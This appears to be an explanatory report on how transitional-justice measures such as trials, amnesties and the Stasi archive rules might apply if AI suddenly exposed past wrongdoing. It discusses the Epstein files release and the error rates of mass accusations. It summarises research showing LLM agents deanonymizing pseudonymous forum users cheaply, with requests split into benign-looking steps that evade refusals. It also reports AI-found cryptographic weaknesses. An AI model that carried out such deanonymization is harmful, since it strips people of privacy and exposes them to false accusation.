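# Transitional justice and the sudden exposure of past wrongdoing by AI

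## Transitional justice and the problem of sudden disclosure

Transitional justice is the set of measures societies use to deal with widespread past wrongdoing, usually after a dictatorship or a war. It covers criminal trials, truth commissions, amnesties, the screening and dismissal of officials, and reparations to victims. Governments used most of these measures long before they had a common name. The UN Security Council had never used the term "transitional justice" before a 2004 UN report, according to *Transitional Justice Key to UN's Work on Rule of Law* (2011), a notice from the International Center for Transitional Justice, a non-governmental organisation.

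Ordinary criminal law assumes that crime is the exception and that the state is detached enough from it to judge fairly. Murphy (2022), in *Technology and Transitional Justice*, argues that neither assumption holds in societies that need transitional justice. Wrongdoing there is "normalized", meaning that the people it targets have to plan their lives around it. It is also collective, since groups commit it against members of other groups. And it is political, since police and soldiers are usually among the perpetrators, so the state cannot claim to be a neutral judge. Murphy therefore gives transitional justice a wider goal than retribution, with prison as one of several means. Perpetrators should face condemnation and have the chance to acknowledge and repair what they did, victims should get recognition, and relations between citizens and officials have to change.

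### The measures

Trials establish individual guilt and can end in prison sentences. Their modern history starts at Nuremberg after the Second World War, where 161 of 199 defendants were convicted. Wilton Park's *Transitional Justice in Contemporary Conflict Resolution* (2026), a background paper for a British diplomatic conference, says Nuremberg set the precedent that individuals, not states, bear guilt for war crimes.

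A truth commission is a temporary official body that investigates and reports on past abuses but cannot convict anyone. Some commissions can summon witnesses, and many end with a public report and recommendations. The first modern ones were set up in Latin America in the 1980s to investigate the disappearance of political opponents under military rule. Argentina created its commission in 1983.

An amnesty is a legal promise not to prosecute. A blanket amnesty covers everyone, while a conditional one requires the person to do something first, such as confess. Athens swore an amnesty as early as 403 BC, after the fall of the Thirty Tyrants, but the conditional kind became famous through South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, set up in 1995 to deal with the crimes of the apartheid era. Applicants had to disclose fully what they had done and show that they had done it for political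 reasons.

Lustration means checking officials and candidates for secret collaboration with a former regime. Depending on the country, collaborators are exposed, dismissed or required to confess. The practice got its name after 1989 in Eastern Europe, where the communist secret police had left files on their informers.

A purge removes people from office for a role in the old regime that was already publicly known, so it doesn't require secret files. The Allies' denazification of Germany after 1945 is the standard early case. In 2000, President de la Rúa of Argentina removed more than 1,500 intelligence agents, including whole sections of the agency at once.

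Scholars disagree about where lustration ends and a purge begins. *Accountability by Numbers* (Bates, Cinar and Nalepa 2019) calls a measure a purge if it treats a whole group as responsible, but not if it considers each person separately. This distinction mostly matches the one between public and secret roles, because membership of an institution is usually public and informing usually is not. Albania's 1995 law is an exception. It barred both former politburo members and secret informers, but spared office-holders who had publicly distanced themselves from the official line. Because of that exemption, the paper classes the law as an individual procedure, even though the politburo members' roles were already public. Bates, Cinar and Nalepa suspect that earlier studies found little effect from either kind of measure because they lumped the two together. A sudden disclosure would blur the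 distinction further by making informers' roles public too.

Reparations give victims money, services, returned property or a public apology. Accounts of modern reparations usually start with West Germany's 1952 agreement to pay Israel and Jewish survivors. Societies can also do less and settle for exposure, which makes a person's past wrongdoing public without further official consequence.

### The problem

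AI systems could make most past wrongdoing in a country discoverable within months, for instance by reading more records than human investigators ever could. This would cause a disclosure shock, a sudden, large release of information about past wrongdoing that outpaces the ability of courts and other institutions to process it. The state would then have to decide who may see the information, whom to punish and whom to forgive. If it decided nothing, the wrongdoing would be exposed by default, and employers, neighbours and blackmailers would act on what they learned.

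These decisions depend on one another. A state that discloses all the information to everyone has little left to offer in return for a confession, because it already knows what the confession would reveal. A state that keeps the information to itself can use it against any politician or judge in the country. Forgiving people before anyone knows what they did may seem prudent at first but scandalous a couple of months later.

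Transitional justice measures offer the closest experience with such decisions, but they were developed around old crimes and mostly around old technology. Lamont and Mema (2023), in *Digital transitional justice*, observed that neither practitioners nor scholars in the field had yet engaged with AI in a sustained way. The evidence on how the measures work comes from dictatorships and wars, so applying it to a disclosure by AI is an inference.

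Besides the effect on victims, stability and legitimacy matter here. Stability is the absence of coups, renewed violence and institutional breakdown. Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that an institution or process has the right to decide. A society can have one without the other. For example, a quiet deal among the powerful may keep the peace for years while most of the public regards it as a swindle.

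### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The most obvious similarity is the number of cases. The genocide in Rwanda left far more cases than the ordinary courts could handle, so the country turned to gacaca, community courts in which, according to Wilton Park, local elders decided cases. AI could also expose more crimes than courts can handle. If it revealed that one in a hundred adults in a country with 50 million adults had committed a serious crime that was never prosecuted, prosecutors would have half a million new suspects. No judiciary has spare capacity on that scale, so most cases would have to be resolved without a trial.

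Elites with something to hide are also a problem after sudden disclosure. Murphy's point about the state as an interested party applies wherever ministers, police chiefs and judges are implicated, and victims notice. OpenGlobalRights' *New trends in transitional justice* reports a 2023 survey of more than 6,600 adults across Ethiopia, in which 64% preferred domestic courts for trials over recent political violence. In Tigray, which had fought a war against the federal government, only 2% did, and 87% wanted an international or partly international court. Tigrayans wanted trials but did not trust the domestic officials who would run them. Implicated elites can also become spoilers, people or groups with the power and motive to wreck or capture an accountability process.

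After a dictatorship, however, there is usually somebody to take over. Bates and her co-authors cite a Human Rights Watch account of Panama after the fall of its ruler Manuel Noriega. All nine Supreme Court judges resigned, the new court replaced 13 of the 19 intermediate appeal judges, and about two-thirds of the 48 trial judges also left. Almost none of the new judges had judicial experience, but at least the country could distinguish them from the old ones. A disclosure that covers the whole population allows no such division, because the replacements come from the same society as the people they replace. A judge hearing a tax fraud case may be waiting to learn whether one of their own old tax returns will be exposed.

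There may also be no change of regime. For Murphy, this does not by itself put a country outside transitional justice. She defines a transitional society by a combination of four circumstances: normalized collective and political wrongdoing, pervasive structural inequality, serious uncertainty about where the country is heading, and fundamental uncertainty about who has the authority to judge. A long-established democracy can come to meet these conditions, and she uses police violence against Black Americans and the disputes around the 2020 election as examples. An AI disclosure could create the uncertainty about authority almost overnight. But suddenly learning of extensive embezzlement would not alone make a country meet all four conditions, and her argument for relaxing the demand for punishment depends on them, so pardoning embezzlers would need a separate argument.

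A government that has just overthrown a dictator usually gains from revealing what the dictator's people did. When AI exposes wrongdoing without a change of regime, the compromised officials are still in office and control the budget of whatever body investigates them. Trials after dictatorships run into the rule that nobody may be punished for an act that was lawful at the time, and torturers have often been able to cite orders and statutes. That rule would, however, be less of an obstacle to prosecuting fraud and sexual abuse, which were mostly crimes when people committed them, though prosecutors would still face statutes of limitation.

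South Africa's commission dealt with killing, abduction, torture and severe ill treatment. Its amnesty required a political motive, and Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the set of courts created by the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, excludes wrongs committed for personal profit. An AI search would expose a wider range of wrongdoing, including many cases of fraud and sexual abuse, as well as affairs, padded CVs and minor lies. A political-motive test would exclude nearly all of these, so a government could not copy South Africa's amnesty without first deciding what should replace that test. It would also have to decide which wrongs are too minor to investigate, which commissions dealing with murder rarely had to do.

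The largest difference may be how quickly and widely the information spreads. South Africans watched their commission's hearings on television over a long period, in an order the commission controlled. A disclosure shock could reveal everything to everyone in the same week. Murphy notes that technology can weaken a state's monopoly over information while strengthening its ability to watch its citizens. Both effects matter here because a government might lose control of the general release and still know more than anyone else about particular people.

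Murphy's essay is conceptual and contains no measurements, but it is useful on how digital evidence affects accountability. Trials for mass atrocities have long relied on witnesses, who may be traumatised, unable to read a map or too frightened to testify. Satellite images, phone recordings and digital reconstructions reduce that dependence. In a case about the destruction of cultural sites in Timbuktu, prosecutors at the International Criminal Court used a platform that combined satellite imagery, photographs and video. The same technology also makes denial easier. Murphy borrows three forms of denial from the sociologist Stanley Cohen. People can deny that something happened, that it deserves its name ("torture" becomes "regrettable excesses"), or that it matters morally. Convincing fakes help most with the first. In 2017 the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad dismissed photographs of tortured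 prisoners as "fake news". In a disclosure shock, every guilty person could make the same claim, but so could every innocent person whom a search or test wrongly marks as guilty (a false positive), and the public would have trouble telling them apart.

Murphy also warns that technology can repeat old patterns of exclusion. A woman without a phone or a network can't use an app for reporting sexual violence, and a database's categories determine in advance who can count as a perpetrator and which acts count as assault. Her figures on internet access, from 2014 and 2016, are dated, but her reasoning applies fully to a search by AI, which can find only wrongs that left a trace. A clerk who stole by bank transfer is easier to catch than a landowner who had people beaten on a farm with no records. A country that treated the search results as complete would disproportionately punish people whose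 wrongs were recorded.

### How researchers measure the effects

For a long time, researchers had few ways to measure the effects of transitional justice. *The Effects of Transitional Justice Mechanisms* (Thoms, Ron and Paris, 2008) surveyed the major studies and found little evidence that the measures did either good or harm. It advised governments in doubt to go gradually and try pilot projects. This is sensible advice, but a government in the middle of a disclosure shock could hardly follow it.

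Most of the evidence since then comes from cross-national datasets. These often have one row for each country in each year, listing the measures the country used and a score for the outcome. Researchers often measure repression with the Cingranelli-Richards index. It rates political killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment separately, from 0 for 50 or more reported cases in the year to 2 for none, and combines the ratings into a scale from 0 to 8. For peace, researchers often count the time until fighting again passes 25 battle deaths. They then use a regression to estimate whether countries with, say, more trials do better afterwards than otherwise similar countries with fewer.

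The early results contradicted one another. *The Quantitative Turn in Transitional Justice Research* (Stewart and Wiebelhaus-Brahm, 2017) reviewed the studies up to about 2011 and traced much of the disagreement to choices made before any statistical analysis. Tricia Olsen, Leigh Payne and Andrew Reiter counted a trial only if it reached a verdict, but included trials of rebels and coup plotters. Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink also counted arrests and indictments, but only in cases against government agents. Olsen's team counted 81 countries that had held trials, Kim and Sikkink counted 48, and only 36 countries were on both lists. One list of truth commissions had 68 entries and another had 28. Timing was also a problem, because Olsen's team compared each country at its transition with the same country five and ten years later, so a trial in year nine was credited with improvements in year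 two.

Payne and Sikkink responded by working together. When their teams compared the two databases, roughly 40% of observations did not match, according to *The Data of Transitional Justice* (Dancy and Sikkink 2023). Their joint project began in 2010 and grew into the Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools (TJET) database, which *Introducing the Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools (TJET) database* (Dancy, Thoms and colleagues 2025) describes as the most comprehensive so far. It covers every country from 1970 to 2020, with over 400 measures of how trials, truth commissions, reparations, amnesties, vetting (including lustration and purges) and UN investigations worked. The measures draw on more than 7,500 case records, with details such as the rank of the accused or whether a commission could compel testimony. Users can choose which countries to compare, including countries such as Canada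 that had neither a change of regime nor a civil war.

Two limits of TJET matter for a disclosure by AI. It covers only measures that respond to physical violence such as killing and torture, so it has no data on how a society fares after it prosecutes or pardons large numbers of fraudsters. It also has no systematic measure of fairness, so a show trial is counted as a prosecution.

### The selection problem

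In a summary for OpenGlobalRights, the TJET team reported that among 99 countries that had been through civil war, holding ten trials was associated with about a 25% lower probability of renewed conflict after ten years of peace, other things being equal.

Countries that adopt these measures usually differ in other ways from those that do not, and they may already be more stable. A government with a loyal army and working courts can put generals on trial, whereas one that fears a coup will probably leave them alone. Ten years later the first country is at peace and the second may not be, so the trials seem to have caused the stability that made them possible. A democracy that collapses after three years also has only three years in which to hold trials, which can make trials appear to help democracies last even if they do not. The bias can also run the other way. If countries with the worst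 pasts are the most eager to set up truth commissions, the commissions will seem to do damage.

Researchers have statistical corrections for this. For example, Kim and Sikkink, and separately Wiebelhaus-Brahm, used two-stage models, first trying to account for why a country adopted a measure and then estimating its effect. But as Stewart and Wiebelhaus-Brahm point out, these models leave out the balance of forces at the transition, because nobody has comparable data on it for many countries. It is the variable researchers would most want to include, because whether the old elite can still fight back plausibly decides both whether trials happen and whether peace lasts.

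Some critics conclude that justice processes merely reflect local politics and have no measurable effect of their own. Dancy and Sikkink answer that anyone who credits political will should collect data on political will and test the idea, and that the fair comparison is with what countries would have been like without the measures, not with an ideal. That is a good reply to people who dismiss every imperfect trial. It does not remove the selection problem, because until somebody collects those data a reader cannot know how much of the correlation belongs to the trials. The pattern of results does count a little in their favour. The same research links prosecutions to more political polarization and to restrictions on civil society organizations, which is awkward for the simple story in which healthy countries hold trials and stay healthy. (A polarized country might also be quicker to prosecute,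 of course.)

According to the OpenGlobalRights summary, these results show protection against the collapse of a democracy but not against its gradual erosion. Both are common. Dancy and Thoms (2025), in *Transitional Justice and the Problem of Democratic Decline*, note that over half of the democracies that emerged from autocracy or went through civil war in the last half-century have since suffered one or the other. An established democracy hit by a disclosure shock is probably in more danger of erosion than of collapse. Selection also makes the historical record look more encouraging than it should for such a country. Most governments in the data had some say over when to begin transitional justice and how much to take on, whereas a disclosure shock would arrive whether or not the courts and the army were ready.

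Experiments avoid the selection problem by leaving the choice to chance. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents different versions of a story, perhaps one in which an official confessed and one in which a journalist caught him, and ask whether the official should keep the job. Because chance decides who reads which version, a clear difference in the answers must come from the story. The method is well suited to questions of legitimacy, though people may judge an invented official more calmly than their own mayor. A field experiment randomises a real measure, such as which villages hold a reconciliation ceremony first, and compares people there with people in villages still waiting. It can detect effects on actual victims, but only for measures small enough to introduce village by village. Nobody can assign trials or amnesties to whole countries at random, so evidence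 on coups and renewed war has to come mostly from cross-national comparisons, despite their faults.

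## How AI could expose past wrongdoing on a large scale

Most of the evidence that a disclosure shock would expose already exists. Banks keep records of transfers, employers keep old emails, and forums keep posts that their writers have long forgotten. People have read only a small fraction of this material, because reading it by hand would usually cost more than it is worth. AI could therefore expose past wrongdoing without new witnesses or confessions if it had access to the records and could read them cheaply.

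Before a stored record can become a public accusation, someone has to obtain it, link it to a named person, recognise a sign of wrongdoing in it and publish the result. AI mostly makes the linking and recognising easier. Until recently it did little to open closed records, but that may be changing. Failing to obtain a record usually protects the guilty, because nobody can act on it. Later failures are more dangerous, because a wrong link or a misread record produces an accusation against an innocent person.

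### Obtaining the records

Records mostly become available through leaks and official releases. A leaker can take only what they can reach, so a leak usually exposes only the customers or staff of one institution. A government can release far more, but it needs many people to decide what to remove before release. Both routes are less likely to expose older wrongdoing, because many companies delete records after some years. Someone who embezzled money in the 1990s may therefore be safer than someone who did it in 2020.

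Encryption protects much of the rest. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods now used on the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start.

Such a discovery could expose past communications as well as future ones because of the way secure connections work. Two computers first use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, and then encrypt their conversation with it. An eavesdropper can record the messages that set up the key, but computing the key from them means solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. If someone later finds a shortcut, they can use the recording to compute the key and read the whole conversation. Websites and messaging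 services can switch to a sounder method, but this protects only new connections, because they cannot re-encrypt copies that other people already hold.

Some organisations probably have such copies. In a notice quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. In earlier guidance about quantum computers, which may one day break the same kinds of encryption, the NSA was especially concerned about information that has to stay secret for a long time. Evidence of wrongdoing often fits that description. For example, proof that a judge took a bribe in 2015 could still end the judge's career in 2035.

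It is unclear how much closer the new findings bring this. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026), neither the companies nor the government has revealed whether the flaws weaken the mathematical assumptions behind the affected standards or break them completely. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of public-key methods. British officials confirmed the discovery but also saw no immediate threat. Researchers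 still expect the attacks to improve, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

A theoretical weakness in cryptography can be far from enough to read an encrypted message. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company's researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Both were substantial research advances, but neither affected any system in production.

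Even a complete break of encryption would not by itself make old messages public. An old message can be read only if someone recorded it at the time, and the organisations best able to record traffic in bulk are intelligence agencies, which rarely publish what they collect. Modern connections also normally use a new key each time, so if finding each key takes a lot of computation, whoever wants to read the messages has to choose targets. A foreign agency that could read a judge's old messages might well prefer to blackmail the judge than to publish them. Broken encryption could therefore give a few organisations power over many people without the public learning anything.

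Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. They pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, so this secrecy may only delay such attacks. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027.

### Linking records to people

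Many people have described their own wrongdoing online under a pseudonym, assuming nobody would bother to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether pseudonyms still prevent identification. They had language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) summarise what an account revealed about its owner, search for people who fitted the description and compare the most promising candidates. The models then either named someone or abstained.

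The researchers report recall and precision. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the method correctly identifies, and precision is the share of its guesses that are right. A cautious method that rarely guesses can have high precision but low recall.

Researchers tested an AI agent with web access on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They knew who these users were because each had linked to their own profile on LinkedIn, the professional network. After the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, the agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. It abstained on nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so searching a million accounts would cost a few million dollars, which many governments and companies could afford.

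In later, larger tests, the method had to find the right match in a fixed pool of candidates. As a baseline, Lermen and colleagues adapted an older technique by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. That technique compares structured data such as ratings and cannot work directly from ordinary prose. The table gives recall at 99% precision, at which one guess in a hundred was wrong.

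| Task | Profiles to match | Candidates | Recall with language models | Recall with older technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users across different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users before and after a one-year gap | about 5,000 | about 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

The film test was hard because the models saw only opinions about films, and almost half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. People who wrote more were much easier to find. At 90% precision, the method identified 3.1% of users with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. This suggests that a person who confessed once from a throwaway account is probably still fairly safe, but someone who has posted under the same name for ten years probably isn't.

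These results probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile isn't really trying to stay anonymous, and in the main tests every profile had a match among the candidates. Matching also gets harder as the pool of candidates grows. For the LinkedIn profiles, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, and the study's rough extrapolation to a million candidates was 45%.

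The researchers also tested their agent on real, partially redacted interviews in which scientists described how they used AI. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent named 11 and seemed to be right about 9, though the researchers had to judge this by hand and could not be certain. Redaction works better on some texts than on others. In a study by Nyffenegger and others, cited by Lermen and colleagues, even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

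However, the models in these tests are about a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. Letting the same model reason for longer raised recall on the LinkedIn task from 36% to 45% at 99% precision. Websites could restrict bulk downloads, and AI companies could train their models to refuse such requests. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about refusals, because each step looks like an ordinary request to summarise, search or rank. In their view, the models recognise the same clues as a skilled investigator would. But the models do this for less money, and the expense of an investigation was most of what had protected people.

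### Reading the records and accusing the innocent

Once a record has a name attached, a language model can search it for signs of crime. Whoever writes the model's instructions decides whether it searches a ministry's email for embezzlement, adultery or disloyalty. It is often impossible to tell from text alone whether someone did wrong. An email asking an accountant to "make this go away" may concern a bribe or a parking ticket, and a violent confession may be a draft of a novel.

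Mistakes in linking and reading add up. If 90% of the links and 90% of the readings are correct, and the mistakes are unrelated, only about 81% of the accusations are correct.

The number of innocent people accused also depends on how many people the search covers. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1%, or 100,000, are guilty of a certain crime. A search that flags 90% of them leads to 90,000 correct accusations. If it also flags 1% of the 9.9 million innocent adults, another 99,000 people are wrongly accused. More than half of the accused are then innocent, even though the search gives the correct result for 99% of innocent people. If it flags only 0.01% of innocent adults, the number wrongly accused falls to 990.

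The share of accusations that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of adults who are guilty, *d* is the share of the guilty whom the search finds, and *f* is the share of the innocent whom it wrongly flags. This share falls as *p* falls, so a search for a rare crime must be much more accurate. The table shows the same calculation for a crime that one adult in 10,000 has committed.

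| Share of adults who are guilty | Innocent people wrongly flagged | Guilty people accused | Innocent people accused | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 90,000 | 99,000 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 90,000 | 990 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

A search that works well for tax evasion could therefore be nearly useless for rare and serious crimes such as murder, for which a false accusation does the most damage.

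A searcher can avoid many false accusations by staying silent in doubtful cases. Lermen and colleagues found this when they varied the share of accounts that had a match. Even when only one account in 10,000 had one, a version of their method could identify about 9% of the users who had a match, with 90% of its identifications correct. The same caution in a search for wrongdoing would leave most of the guilty undiscovered. A prosecutor might accept that, but a website that earns money from accusations has less reason to.

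In a real disclosure, nobody would know the error rate at first. Lermen and colleagues could calculate theirs because they knew who owned the accounts, whereas someone searching for undiscovered crimes has no list of the guilty to check against. Investigators could check a random sample of accusations by hand to estimate how many are correct. That would take time, and meanwhile others with the same records could publish their own accusations.

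### The Epstein files

AI changes publication less than the other steps, since anyone could already put a document online. A recent American case shows how much harm publication can do. Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted child sex offender who knew many powerful people, died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial. On 19 November 2025, President Trump signed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its files on Epstein in a searchable and downloadable format. The House of Representatives had passed it 427 to 1.

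On 30 January 2026, six weeks after the deadline, the Department of Justice (2026) published more than 3 million pages, over 2,000 videos and 180,000 images. This brought the total to nearly 3.5 million pages. More than 500 lawyers and reviewers worked on the release, with instructions to redact material only to protect victims and their families. The department withheld duplicates, privileged documents, depictions of violence and unrelated material.

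Anyone could download the files and have a language model search or summarise them. Volunteers also built tools that made the files easier to browse, such as Jmail, a website that displays Epstein's emails like a Gmail inbox. According to Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026), a sworn declaration in a lawsuit over the redactions identified the department's review platform as Everlaw, which offers AI tools. It was unclear whether the reviewers had used Everlaw's generative AI features.

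The release exposed many victims whose identities it was supposed to protect. Within days, lawyers told a New York judge that it had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims, and the department withdrew several thousand documents and media files. PBS News' *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (2026) reports that the exposed material included names, email addresses and nude photographs showing faces. The Wall Street Journal examined the files for victims' names, and To Vima's *Epstein files release exposes names of at least 43 victims* describes one crude mistake, in which reviewers redacted only one name on a long list of victims.

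The department replied that only 0.1% of the released pages had turned out to contain unredacted information identifying victims. OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) pointed out that this figure, if accurate, would still mean more than 3,000 pages. The collection was so large that a small error rate again did a lot of damage.

Survivors faced press intrusion, abusive messages and death threats, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In DOJ's botched Epstein release, confusion may be the goal*. Investigative reporters at the German broadcaster DW found that inconsistent redactions in the audio files also revealed sensitive information, and that the protections apparently did not cover alleged witnesses and informants. Withdrawing a file does little to protect the people named in it once others have downloaded it.

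People with no part in Epstein's crimes were at risk too. A department official quoted by KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, said the department had redacted the names of female victims but not of any men, although it also redacted the names of law enforcement staff. The files contain Epstein's contact book and the flight logs of his planes, so many names appear for harmless reasons. Searching for a name doesn't show why it appears, so a reader has to open the document to learn whether it concerns a crime or something harmless, such as a dinner. The same official said that some of Epstein's victims had later become participants, so the department could not neatly separate the people to protect from those to expose.

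Some of Epstein's acquaintances had lost positions after earlier, smaller releases. The British government dismissed Peter Mandelson as ambassador to Washington in September 2025 over his emails to Epstein. That November, Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, left OpenAI's board after a congressional committee published his correspondence with Epstein. Neither departure required a court finding that the man had broken the law. The best-known conviction of an associate did not depend on the mass release, since a jury had found Ghislaine Maxwell guilty of sex trafficking in 2021.

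The files also drew attention to the authorities. In November 2026, the House Oversight Committee concluded that Epstein's crimes after 2005 had been preventable and blamed "repeated failures" by law enforcement and federal prosecutors, according to PBS News' *4 key findings in the Jeffrey Epstein report* (2026). The Republican-led committee also criticised the Republican administration for mishandling the release, according to Newsday's *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026). The department insisted that it had published every document the Act required, but CBS News' *What's missing from the Epstein files* lists numerous gaps. Readers who already suspected a cover-up could not tell whether a gap was clerical or deliberate.

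The case is only a partial model for a disclosure by AI, because it concerned one man's circle and Congress ordered the release. In several ways the department had an easier task than a government would have in a disclosure shock. It held the files itself, it had ten weeks and hundreds of reviewers, and the law specified whom to protect, yet it still exposed the victims.

### Forged evidence and false denials

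The Justice Department warned that the Epstein release might include fake images, documents or videos, because it contained everything the public had sent to the FBI that fell under the Act. A forgery is more credible when the papers around it are genuine. Someone who leaks a company's archive could add a few invented emails about a rival, and a search would treat them like the real ones. Forgers used to give themselves away through small inconsistencies, but a language model can now write months of plausible correspondence in an official's style.

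Independent copies are probably the best defence against forgery. A bank transfer leaves a record at both banks, and the recipient of an email usually has a copy, so a forger would have to alter records in several places. Diaries and private recordings often exist in only one copy. Even an authentic record can be false. Some secret-police officers, for example, exaggerated what their informers had done.

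A digital signature can show who signed a document and that nobody has changed it since. But most digital signatures rely on RSA or elliptic-curve methods, which Prince warned about. Anyone able to compute a minister's private key could use it to sign a forged letter, and the letter would pass the usual check. A mathematical advance that let people decrypt old messages might also make it harder to prove that the messages were genuine.

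All this doubt also helps guilty people dismiss true evidence as fake, as Assad did. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Officials can also dismiss evidence on someone else's behalf, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether they are right. Just after warning about fakes, the Justice Department said that some of the documents contained false claims about President Trump, which people had submitted to the FBI shortly before the 2020 election. The claims may well be false, since anyone can send the FBI a tip. But the department answers to the president, and the reason it gave was that somebody would already have used the claims against him if they had any credibility. That is a guess about what his opponents would have done, and it doesn't give readers who distrust the department a way to check the claims.

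The value of a denial also depends on how often accusations are wrong. Suppose that everyone accused in the first example, where 1% of adults are guilty, insists that the evidence is fake or mistaken. If the search wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, more than half of the denials are true, and the 90,000 guilty people can hide among the innocent. If it wrongly flags 0.01%, about 99 in every 100 denials are false. Guilty people's denials are then much less believable, but the 990 innocent people accused will also find it very hard to convince anyone.

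## Who may read the files: secret-police archives after 1989

The closest precedent for a sudden release of private records is the opening of the communist secret-police archives after 1989. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees at the end and about 200,000 informers, though historians dispute both figures. It left 111 kilometres of files, many containing reports by colleagues, friends and sometimes spouses on one another. Germany let people read their own files under detailed rules. In several other countries, lists of alleged informers reached the public all at once.

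### The German rules

Some East German politicians wanted to restrict access to the files. Rainer Eppelmann, a pastor who became defence minister in 1990, feared denunciations and revenge, and prominent West Germans also objected to opening them. Names came out anyway. In January 1990, the authorities in the West German state of Hesse had a list of 23 prominent informers from a defecting Stasi officer. One of them, the lawyer Wolfgang Schnur, was leading a party in East Germany's first free election, and the public learned of his past in the last days of the campaign.

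After reunification, the German parliament settled who may read the Stasi's files by passing the Stasi Records Act in December 1991. The law is available in English as BStU's *Stasi Files Act* (1991). BStU is the German abbreviation for the federal commissioner who ran the archive until 2021.

The Act first gave all the files to one custodian, the commissioner. Anyone who had Stasi records had to report them to the commissioner and hand them over on request, including any copies. People could keep records that were their own property, but they had to let the commissioner copy them. The German intelligence services had to surrender everything they had on people the Stasi had spied on, and could not keep duplicates. This made it harder for the new state to use Stasi secrets for blackmail.

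The commissioner's staff then work out what role each person played. The Act distinguishes people the Stasi deliberately spied on, its employees and informers, people who benefited from its help, and third parties who merely appear in someone else's file. Staff decide a person's role separately for each piece of information, according to why the Stasi recorded it, so the same person can be an informer in one file and a victim in another.

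People can ask for their own Stasi files without giving a reason. They have to prove their identity, which prevents unauthorised access, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Requesting to View One's Own File*. Someone the Stasi spied on can read the file, obtain copies and then ask for the real names behind the informers' code names. The archive provides a name if the file identifies the informer with certainty, even if the informer wants it kept secret. The main exception is for informers who were under 18 at the time. Informers can see their personal records too, but they need a legitimate reason to see the reports they wrote about others.

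Before handing over copies, staff black out personal information about other victims and third parties. The Act also generally forbids anyone to use information the Stasi gathered by spying on a person against that person. If a Stasi report mentions that a teacher had an affair, the school cannot use it against the teacher. Prosecutors may use such material only for crimes connected with the regime and a list of other serious offences, such as murder. A person who disputes an entry can have the objection noted in the file.

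Employers have a much narrower right. Public bodies can ask whether a judge, an official or a member of parliament worked for the Stasi, and for some posts the person has to consent. The commissioner checks that the request serves a permitted purpose. Staff do not report anything a person did before turning 18, or people who agreed to inform but never supplied any information. The employer then decides whether to dismiss the person. The Act originally allowed such checks for only 15 years, but parliament has since extended the period.

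Researchers and journalists apply separately. Archive staff search for relevant material and check it for personal information before the applicant sees it, according to *Antrag auf Zugang zu den Stasi-Unterlagen Gewährung für Forschung und Medien*, a description on the German government's FIM-Portal. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stasi Files Expose Past Injustices* reported in January 1992 that journalists were already likening the arrangement to government censorship. They also had to return original documents, some of which their employers had reportedly bought for large sums.

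Joachim Gauck, the first commissioner, was proud of the result. Gill (1993) quotes him as saying that the Act gave victims full access, allowed extensive vetting and let the public see how the regime had used its power. Gill's title, *Alle Staatsgewalt geht von den Akten aus* ("All state authority emanates from the files"), plays on the German constitution, under which all state authority emanates from the people.

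### What happened after the opening

Bundesarchiv (2025), the federal archive that has held the files since 2021, counts 7,540,177 requests in total up to June 2025, about 3.5 million of them from private citizens. Most of the rest came from public authorities. Up to 2020, BStU counted 3,448,427 requests to vet public employees or settle pension matters, but only 38,430 from researchers and the media. The number of requests often exceeded 400,000 a year in the early 1990s. Since 2021 it has been about 41,000 a year, according to the German parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag.

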